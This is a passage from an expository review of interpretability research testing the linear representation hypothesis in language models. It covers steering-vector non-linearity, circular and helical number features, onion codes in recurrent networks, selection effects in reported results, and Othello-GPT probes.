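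h_L = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁) + … + F_L(h_{L−1})

This is a plain sum, but every term after the first depends on the state before it. If one adds v to the state h_q, all the later terms change, and the new final state is

h′_L = h_L + v + Σ_{j>q} [Fⱼ(h′_{j−1}) − Fⱼ(h_{j−1})]

The residual connection carries the vector v to the end, but the terms in brackets are added to it, and they depend on everything else in the state. The response would be linear only if their sum were the same for every input and doubled when v doubled.

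This rule can fail even when the state is a single number and the only non-linear part is F(h) = max(0, h). The table shows the effect of adding 1 to the state before the layer.

| State | Output without steering | Output after adding 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Hewitt also points out that the sum has little to do with residual connections. A network without them fits the same form if the latest layer's output has a weight of 1 and all earlier outputs have a weight of 0.

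Another source of non-linearity is normalisation, which rescales a hidden state to a standard size as part of each layer's computation. Suppose h and v are perpendicular and both have length one. After rescaling h + αv to length one, the component along v is α/√(1 + α²) and the component along h is 1/√(1 + α²). At α = 1 both are 0.71. At α = 3 they are 0.95 and 0.32, so tripling the strength increases the component along v by only a third and cuts the rest of the state by more than half. This may be one reason strong steering damages text. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* describes a related criticism, that adding a vector can change a hidden state's length so much that the result is unlike anything the model encountered in training. Some researchers therefore rotate the state towards v without changing its length.

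For weak steering, the approximation behind relation maps makes the response look linear. If J(x) is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the output scores for an input x, then

change in scores ≈ αJ(x)v

For small α, the steering effect is proportional to α in any smooth network and for any vector, including a random one, so this proportionality isn't evidence that v represents a concept. An effect that stays much the same when x changes would be better evidence, but in steering experiments the effect often varies with x.

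Hewitt grants that training may favour functions that respond fairly predictably to added vectors, because residual connections make such functions easier to learn. That would explain why steering works as often as it does. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be established by experiment.

### One direction for four tasks

In November 2026, Hewitt published two experiments that exploit this non-linearity. They target Olah's two conditions for linear features, which are that intensity is represented by scaling and composition by addition.

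Hewitt trained the steering vectors by gradient descent to make suitable responses to a set of prompts more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. In one task, on negative sentiment, the prompts asked for ordinary things, such as a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and another language model judged whether the answers were negative in tone.

Hewitt trained a single direction v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steered the model towards the first task only, α₂v towards the second only, and so on. A larger multiple of v produced a different behaviour rather than more of the same one, so the vector's length did not measure the intensity of a concept in this experiment.

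A layer with simple non-linear neurons can do this. In an invented example, let x be the amount of v in the hidden state, and let the output for task i be

tᵢ = max(0, x − i + 1) − 2 max(0, x − i) + max(0, x − i − 1)

This output is 1 when x equals i and 0 when x is any other whole number. The layer triggers only task 1 at strength 1, only task 2 at strength 2, and so on.

In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, each to steer towards a different task. Their sum steered towards a third, unrelated task. If vectors combined as concepts do, the sum should have produced both behaviours at once. Another small example shows how a sum can produce a third behaviour instead. Let x and y be the amounts of v₁ and v₂, and let the strengths of the three tasks be t₁ = max(0, x − y), t₂ = max(0, y − x) and t₃ = max(0, x + y − 1).

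| Added vector | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Steering vectors for ordinary purposes don't always combine well either. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two models towards users' writing preferences in summaries and emails. The more vectors they combined, the less clearly each trait appeared in the text. This failure is milder than Hewitt's because the traits faded without turning into something else. Sums of function vectors, however, worked well in Llama 2.

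### Are trained vectors unnatural?

An obvious objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Gradient descent searches all possible directions for one with the required effects, and may find one that ordinary text would never produce. The linear representation hypothesis concerns the features a model itself uses. On this view, it does not cover how the model reacts to a vector designed to confuse it, and differences in means or autoencoder directions would be fairer tests.

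Hewitt anticipated this objection and disagrees. Trained vectors steer better than differences in means and have fewer side effects, so Hewitt finds it odd to dismiss them as less genuine. An average of many hidden states in thousands of dimensions is also a peculiar object. In the answer-letter example, the mean difference was (1, 0), although neither pair differed by that vector. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

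The reply is a problem for anyone whose evidence for a concept direction is that steering with it succeeds. If successful steering were enough, Hewitt's single direction would represent four different concepts, one at each strength. One can avoid this by adding a requirement, for instance that ordinary texts with and without the concept differ along v, and by about the amount added when steering. Differences in means meet the first part by construction, at least for the texts used to compute them. A neuron's output vector is arguably natural for a different reason, since the model itself adds multiples of it. But with such a requirement, steering alone no longer establishes that v represents the concept, and much of the evidence comes from meeting the requirement.

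The experiments are weaker evidence about what models do with the concepts in ordinary text. They show that the later layers can respond to a direction in a highly non-linear way, but they don't establish that this happens with the directions that negative reviews produce. Hewitt acknowledges that some directions may be truly linear. Hewitt's mainly practical conclusion is that researchers should expect a model to respond to any intervention in complex ways, and should rely on thorough evaluation instead of assuming linearity.

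### Different vectors with the same effect

Hewitt's experiments show that one direction can have several effects. Different directions can also have the same effect. If the later layers read only the first entry of a two-entry hidden state, adding (1, 5) has exactly the same effect as adding (1, −5), even though the two vectors have a cosine of −0.92. We can't tell from behaviour alone which of them, if either, matches the difference in hidden states between texts with and without the concept.

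Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turned this into a general argument. A parameter is identifiable if no other value would produce the same observations. For weak steering, the output depends on v only through J(x)v. If there is a vector v₀ with J(x)v₀ = 0, then

J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and so does v plus any multiple of v₀. If such a v₀ exists, infinitely many different vectors steer identically.

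The algebra is correct, but whether a suitable v₀ exists is an empirical question. The same v₀ has to satisfy the condition for every prompt, and J(x) differs between prompts. A transformer's vocabulary also has many more entries than its hidden states have dimensions, so J(x) need not map any direction to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vary appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But they acknowledge that they didn't verify that the directions with little variation are the ones that have no effect on the later layers' output. They also used only 200 prompts. If each prompt contributed one hidden state, the states could vary in at most 199 dimensions, so most dimensions were bound to show no variation.

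Their experiments covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in the Llama model and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They computed v as a difference in means, added a random perpendicular vector of length one, and had classifiers score the texts generated with and without this addition. The scores differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen; effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. In a test with different kinds of prompts, however, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

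The random vectors did affect the later layers, despite these small differences. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vector as long as v, adding it shifted the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as steering with v did. A vector with J(x)v₀ = 0 would have barely shifted them. Replacing v with a random vector of the same length caused a larger shift, which they stress, but a replacement also removes v, so the hidden state moves about √2 times as far. If the scores responded equally in all directions, the shift from adding the vector would be 0.71 times the shift from the replacement. In Qwen the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. The experiment therefore shows that quite different output distributions can receive similar scores for a trait, which is a weaker result than the theorem describes.

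They also compared each difference in means with the direction in which the hidden states varied most. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, but led to similar trait scores. Similar scores are informative only if both vectors changed the trait, since two vectors with no effect would also produce similar scores.

Other work supports the general conclusion with fewer complications. Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats that differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction or worked examples. The vectors had about the same average effect, but the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Random noise can't explain this range, because vectors built from different samples of a few hundred questions in one format had cosines above 0.99. In 2024 jacob g w, a participant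 in a research training programme, found many mutually perpendicular vectors that triggered very similar behaviour in one model. If several perpendicular vectors produce the same behaviour, one vector's success doesn't show that it is the direction for that behaviour.

Broad traits raise a further problem, because a vector's effect depends on how the trait is measured. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the same vectors at the same strength while four open-weight models answered questionnaires about risk and performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the answers were largely separate from those that changed the behaviour. A "risk-taking" vector tested only on questionnaires could therefore be a direction for describing oneself as a risk-taker. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude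 was a more specific test, because the predicted answer was six, a number that neither word contains. A vague trait such as risk-taking rarely allows such a precise prediction.

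## Do circular and other multidimensional features count against linear representation?

A steering vector, like a word offset, represents a concept as a single direction. This is easiest to defend for a concept with two values, such as male and female, because a straight line passes through any two points. Concepts with more values can form other shapes. In several language models, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and whole numbers lie on a kind of helix. These cases show that not every concept has a single direction, but most of them are consistent with other parts of the linear representation hypothesis.

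### Why a circle has no constant offset

If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius one, each day is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees after the one before.

| Day | Position | Offset to the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | (−0.38, 0.78) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.85, 0.19) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.68, −0.54) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0.00, −0.87) |
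| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (0.68, −0.54) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.85, 0.19) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | (0.38, 0.78) |

The first two offsets point 51.4 degrees apart, and the offsets from Monday and Thursday are almost opposite. All seven add up to zero, so a difference in means for "one day later" would be the zero vector. Yet the step is the same operation every time, a rotation by 51.4 degrees:

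(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

A relation map can represent this exactly if its matrix W is the rotation and its constant b is zero, but a word offset can't represent it at all.

The 2013 analogy test could easily miss the problem. If we add the Monday-to-Tuesday offset to Wednesday's vector and exclude the words in the question, the nearest remaining day is Thursday, which is correct. If we add the same offset to Friday's vector, the nearest remaining day is again Thursday, but the correct answer is Saturday.

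### Finding circles in language models

Two unrelated concepts also take up two dimensions, so a circle is only interesting if it doesn't split into simpler parts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift the axes so that it separates into two parts, a and b, that are either statistically independent or never active together. Independent parts satisfy p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude might for place names. Parts are never active together when, for example, each breed of dog has its own axis. A feature that no rotation splits this way is irreducible. The weekday circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. For example, if the first is 1, the second has to be 0.

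Real hidden states are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the definition with two scores. One measures how much information the two coordinates still share after the plane is rotated to make them as independent as possible. The other measures how many of the points fit into a narrow band across the plane. A high score here would suggest that the feature is often inactive along some direction.

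They then used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 small (2019) and Mistral 7B (2023). They grouped autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. When they ranked 1,000 groups by the two scores, weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. In Mistral they found circles for weekdays and months.

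Engels and colleagues found few other shapes that they could interpret. They don't know whether multidimensional features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their search method misses them. The circles refute the claim that all features are one-dimensional, but they are little help in estimating what share of features are exceptions.

### What the models do with the weekday circle

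Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B (2024) answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

They took the hidden state at the word for the starting day, moved it to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all the prompts. In early layers this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. When they tried points at other angles and distances from the centre, the answer depended on the angle. The models therefore read the starting day from a two-dimensional structure.

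*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B (2024) is asked which month comes six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic instead find the answer by rotating along a circle. In Llama, the addition happens in layer 18 at the last token, and no circle for the answer reliably appears there until layers 22 to 25.

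The best evidence comes from moving hidden states between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues took the part of the state that represents the sum in "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they instead moved it from a question about six months after August into an unrelated addition, the model completed the addition with 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as two questions whose answer is March but whose sums are 3 and 15, led to different numbers, whereas a month circle would have given both the same position.

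In layer 18, 28 neurons perform most of this calculation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Engels and colleagues were right that the circle at the input affects the answer, but at least in this model the circle stores the day, and the calculation takes place elsewhere.

The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

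Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day halfway to its neighbour along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. The time of day therefore behaves like an ordinary concept direction, almost perpendicular to the weekday circle.

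Moving the state steadily around the ring in layer 2 changed the model's output in seven steps instead of smoothly. The weekday tokens cause much of this pattern, though it persists more weakly without them. Sentences that express doubt, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", lay closer to the centre but still near the line for one of the days, rather than between the two.

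These results suggest another description, in which each weekday has its own direction and a longer vector means more certainty about that day. This would fit Olah's condition that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. But the seven directions share a plane, and treating them as unrelated features would leave out their calendar order.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a more elaborate arrangement. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted the hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and Llama-3.1-8B with the formula

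h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C maps these nine numbers to a full hidden state. The first number places a on a line according to its size, and each value of T adds a circle that a goes around once every T numbers. For T = 2 the circle reduces to a line, because the sine is zero for every whole number and the cosine only separates even from odd. Adding 1 moves the state a fixed distance along the size line and rotates it around the circles by 180, 72, 36 and 3.6 degrees. Size and parity therefore each have a single direction, but the last digit needs at least a circle.

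Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this structure. They gave it a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the hidden state at that number with the point on the fitted helix for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. They compared this with inserting the real hidden state, only its component along the directions of greatest variation, or a polynomial fit.

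| Task | Real state | Main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

The helix captures most of what the model needs for addition and subtraction. It does worse than the main directions on multiplication and division, so the hidden states probably contain further structure that the model uses for these tasks.

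Adding two numbers on a dial means adding their angles, which requires products:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Adding the two hidden states cannot produce these products. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, attention heads copy both numbers to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and later layers convert it into a word. The computation is non-linear even if the representation lies in a small linear subspace.

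### Curves that a linear probe can read

A linear probe can predict a feature accurately even when the model represents it along a curve, so the probe's success doesn't rule out curvature. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters already on the current line. A linear probe after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in this count, which might suggest that the model represents it along a single direction.

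But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. It took six dimensions to capture 95% of the curve's variation. When they replaced one count's position in those six dimensions with another's, the model broke the line in a different place. The probe's direction is good for reading the count, but the average hidden state moves in a different direction from 40 to 50 characters than from 90 to 100.

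In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) explain why a model might bend a line in this way. If a quantity z between 0 and 1 lies on a straight line, a linear formula can only rise or fall steadily with z, so it can't peak in the middle. If the model also stores z², the linear combination z − z² is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. Each extra bend lets later layers compute more functions of z linearly.

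Modell and colleagues also argue that distance along such a curve can match distance between the concepts. For the years in GPT-2 small, distance along the curve didn't match the number of years between dates, because recent years were too far apart. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when GPT-2 came out. They add that the weekday and month circles look round only from one angle and weave up and down in a third dimension.

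### Circles in static embeddings

Static embeddings contain circles too. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives them from translation symmetry in text, meaning that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The table below applies the same idea to the seasons, using invented values for the logarithms of their co-occurrence ratios.

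| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| autumn | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| winter | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The two strongest patterns in this table have an eigenvalue of 1.0, and the other two have 0.2. The first strong pattern assigns 1 to spring and −1 to autumn, the second assigns 1 to summer and −1 to winter, and both assign 0 to the remaining seasons. If word vectors contain only these two patterns, the seasons lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), up to a common scale, so each season is a quarter turn after the last. With more than four words, the weaker patterns are faster waves, which produce the extra bends that Modell and colleagues saw.

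The months form a circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The circle remained when Karkada, Korchinski and their co-authors removed the co-occurrence data for every pair of months. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, so their co-occurrences with the months are enough to recover the months' order.

The theory is closely related to the one that explains king and queen. Attributes with two values, such as male and female, give parallelograms, while attributes that vary along a scale or a cycle give curves. Circles in transformers therefore strengthen the connection with word2vec, if anything, because the theory predicts both shapes from one cause in both kinds of network. But they also show that the constant offset was a special case even for static embeddings. The 2013 questions were badly suited to reveal this because they mostly compared two forms or two categories.

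The circular features for numbers also have counterparts in older embeddings. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in GloVe, in FastText (another static embedding) and in every language model they examined. The raw frequencies of numbers in text have the same periods, perhaps partly because people favour round numbers.

Such a pattern doesn't guarantee that the last digit is readable. Suppose a model stores each number as its last digit plus three times its number of tens. The average for numbers ending in 7 is then 3 higher than for those ending in 4, but 7 and 14 both get the value 7. Fu and colleagues found a real case of this when they trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger pattern with period 10, yet a linear probe for the last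 digit did no better than chance. In the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

### Codes that use length to mark position

The clearest example of a model's memory not being linearly readable comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRU networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Before repeating them, the network has to hold the entire sequence in one vector.

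The smallest networks did this with what the researchers call an onion representation. Each symbol has a direction, and its position in the sequence sets the length of its vector. In a simplified example, let a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (−1, 0), and multiply the first, second and third symbols by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "b a c" becomes

(0, 1) + 0.1 (1, 0) + 0.01 (−1, 0) = (0.09, 1)

The largest part of this vector points towards b, so the network writes "b" and subtracts it. This leaves (0.09, 0), which points towards a. Subtracting 0.1a leaves (−0.01, 0), which points towards c. The network can recover every symbol, but only by subtracting the larger components first.

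Csordás and colleagues tested this by trying to change one symbol in the stored sequence. One method assumed that each position has its own linear subspace, a second assumed a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and a third used the onion code. The table shows how often the network then repeated the edited sequence correctly.

| Size of the hidden state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion code |
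|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the networks of size 64, neither linear probes nor small non-linear ones could read the whole sequence at once. Only probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. Larger networks used a separate subspace for each position, consistent with linear representation. The smaller networks probably lacked the space to do the same, since 30 symbols in nine positions would require 270 distinguishable directions in only 64 dimensions.

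The onion code shows that training can produce a representation no linear probe can read. Whether it matters for language models is uncertain, because it suits a task in which the network needs its memories in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues didn't look for it in transformers. They point out that large models also have far more to represent than they have dimensions, so they could face the same pressure.

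### Which claim does each case refute?

Lee and colleagues list onions, circles and spirals as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. These cases, which include a spiral for the periodic table in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, do not all refute the same claim.

| Case | One direction per concept | Linear readability | Additive composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays in transformers | Refuted | Holds for each day | Mostly holds |
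| Numbers in transformers | Refuted, except for size and parity | Holds | Holds approximately |
| Characters per line in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Refuted | Holds | Partly tested, holds |
| Last digit in an LSTM | Not tested | Refuted | Not tested |
| Onion code in small GRUs | Refuted | Refuted | Holds |

How well a linear probe can read a feature depends on what the probe has to return. On the weekday circle, the dot product with Monday's direction is enough to recognise Monday, because it is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day. But if we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best linear formula for the number explains only 66% of the variance, and gives 2 for Monday and about 0.8 for Tuesday. Real representations have extra bends, which make better formulas possible.

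The onion code is the most surprising case because its stored vector is a plain sum, although researchers usually present it as the furthest departure from linearity. Replacing one symbol changes the vector by the same amount whatever the other symbols are. But the code violates the assumption that different concepts have different directions. "a in first place" and "a in second place" share a direction, so no linear formula can separate the sum into its terms. Greater length along that direction also doesn't mean more of the same concept. Hewitt found the same with a steering vector that triggered four tasks at four strengths.

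None of these cases is strong evidence against additive composition. The work on numbers supports it, since Kantamneni and Tegmark could approximate the state at the last token by adding the helices for a, b and a + b. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

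### Is a circle still linear?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a circle lies in a plane, and that a plane is as linear as a line. Engels and colleagues accept this in a note to their paper, where they explain that by "non-linear" they meant only that the subspace has more than one dimension. Yao and colleagues agree. A change of coordinates that turns lines into lines also turns planes into planes, so a claim about a plane is just as well defined. Modell and colleagues write the revised hypothesis as

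h = Σ ρ_f v_f

where ρ_f is how strongly feature f is present and v_f is a vector of length one somewhere in that feature's subspace. The original hypothesis is the special case in which v_f never changes. This fits Olah's view that adding features together matters more than how many dimensions each one has.

The reply is correct, but it can make the hypothesis very hard to refute. Any seven vectors lie in a subspace of at most seven dimensions, so "the weekdays lie in a linear subspace" would be true even if their vectors were random. If the seven vectors are linearly independent, a linear formula can also assign any value to each of them. Lee and colleagues have a similar worry about the weak form.

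The revised hypothesis makes a meaningful claim only if the subspaces are small, different features use different ones, and their contributions add up. The last condition is testable, and Gupta and colleagues came close to testing it. They collected tens of thousands of web excerpts that ended in a weekday and made seven versions of each, changing only the day. In Llama-3.1-8B, the states for any one weekday varied widely across excerpts, typically lying 0.65 times the ring's radius from their centre. If the effects of context and weekday add, subtracting the average of an excerpt's seven versions should remove the effect of context. After this subtraction, the typical distance fell to 0.23 times the radius, and the days separated into seven clear clusters.

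The remaining scatter means addition is only approximate, and some contexts also made the whole ring larger or smaller. Still, the results could have contradicted addition, for instance if different contexts had turned the ring by different angles. The onion code would pass this test but fail the requirement of separate subspaces, so the revised hypothesis is false for at least some small recurrent networks.

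## How much do selection effects inflate the reported successes?

Circles and onion codes show that some features don't have a single direction, while many probes and steering vectors suggest that others do. These examples don't show how common linear features are, because researchers chose which concepts to test, how to test them and which results to report. Those choices create a selection effect if they favour one kind of result.

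### How repeated attempts produce successes

Suppose a test for a concept direction gives a false positive 5% of the time when no such direction exists. If a researcher runs it 20 times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A researcher who tests 20 layers at a 5% significance threshold and reports only the best one could find a non-existent direction about 64% of the time if the tests were independent. In practice, the figure is lower because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. A threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20 tests brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%.

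Picking the best setting also inflates scores when there is no significance test. If a vector has a true accuracy of 50% in every layer and the test has 50 questions, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 7 percentage points either way. The best of 32 independent layers would score around 65% on average.

Researchers make many such choices, starting with the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used 36 of the 154 behaviour datasets in a public collection, following the selection in an earlier study. This keeps the results comparable but leaves the other 118 datasets untested. The word pairs matter too. Park and colleagues had to leave out every word that LLaMA-2 splits into several tokens. Researchers also choose the model, layer, token position and steering strength. For the steering method *LocUS* (2026), they tried ten strengths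 for each combination of model and task. The prompt format also matters. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same task are nearly perpendicular.

The choice of metric can have a large effect. DoLa, a steering method, uses the logit lens to favour words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. Its inventors reported that it raised one TruthfulQA score for the first Llama model (2023) from 0.41 to 0.64. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found that the calculation had treated the method's raw scores as log probabilities, which can favour answers because of their length. With proper probabilities, the score rose only to 0.52.

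Finally, researchers may use only linear tools. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) points out that sparse autoencoders recover a feature only if the model encodes it linearly, so a search that relies on them will miss any other features. Lee and colleagues took a subset of the hundreds of papers that mention the linear representation hypothesis and sorted them by how they used it. Nearly 40 used the hypothesis to justify a linear method, eleven offered supporting examples, six offered counterexamples, and two tested it statistically. The subset isn't a random sample, but it shows how a paper can add to the apparent support for the hypothesis without testing it.

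*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) measured one selection effect directly. The method trains a small autoencoder on a collection of steering vectors to get 16 candidate directions, then discards those that fail several checks, including one for how consistently they steer. A control experiment used 16 randomly chosen vectors from the collection as the candidates instead. In seven settings, at least one random vector passed the checks, and in five of those seven, the vectors that passed scored higher than a difference in means. The autoencoder still helped, since 36 of its candidates passed compared with 13 random vectors, but part of the high score came from discarding candidates that failed the checks.

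### Function vectors and task vectors in more models

Most steering methods first appeared in papers that tested only a few models. Da Silva and colleagues tried three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They compared each model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt to how much of it the vector could recover with none. The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations that reached each level of recovery.

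| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The search for the best settings covered every layer, eight numbers of attention heads and eight strengths, or 2,048 combinations for a model with 32 layers. Its result was the highest score on a test of only 50 word pairs. The rise from 20% to 52% at the 90% level may have occurred because the default settings suit some models badly, but the best of so many scores will also be partly luck.

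The failures are more informative because the search favoured success. In about a quarter of the combinations, no setting restored even half of the accuracy. Several model families showed no improvement, and some models got worse. On capitals in Mistral-7B v0.3 (2024), the function vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, whereas Todd and colleagues needed only ten in GPT-J. Task vectors did better in large models and worked reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters.

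DoLa's gains were even less general. Of the ten models in that test, only the first Llama and Pythia improved clearly on TruthfulQA, and the largest Qwen 2 model's score fell from 0.63 to 0.46. *SteeringControl* (2025) found that the success of five other methods also depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour.

These results show that early reports overstated how widely the methods work. They are weaker evidence about whether models represent tasks linearly, because a function vector can fail when researchers pick the wrong heads, as Hu and colleagues found for addition in Llama-3-8B. But any failure is easy to explain away like this, so a claim that a new model represents a task linearly needs its own evidence.

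### Othello-GPT: discovery or redefinition?

Choosing how to define a concept can also turn a failure into a success. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's black and white discs by flipping them over. The model saw only lists of earlier moves, never a board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), non-linear probes could read the positions of the discs from its hidden states, but linear probes did poorly.

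In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels for each square from black, white or empty to "mine" (a disc of the player about to move), "yours" (a disc of the opponent) or empty. The accuracies below are the lowest and highest across layers.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 34–37% |
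| Guessing each square's most common state | 62% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 62–75% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 63–99% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 91–99.6% |

A small example shows why the labels matter so much. One axis has "mine" at 1 and "yours" at −1, and another has black to move at 1 and white to move at −1. Black discs then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them. A non-linear probe can still separate them by learning to multiply the two coordinates, because the product is 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one.

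Although the labels had been redefined, they captured something the model uses. Nanda and colleagues added the probe directions to the hidden states to change a disc's owner, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from a more complicated non-linear method. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Labels that merely happened to suit a linear probe would have been unlikely to pass these tests. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found almost the same probe accuracies, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

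The explanation of how Othello-GPT finds legal moves is still incomplete. Late in the game, the model often computes them in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board, so it may have another way to find them.

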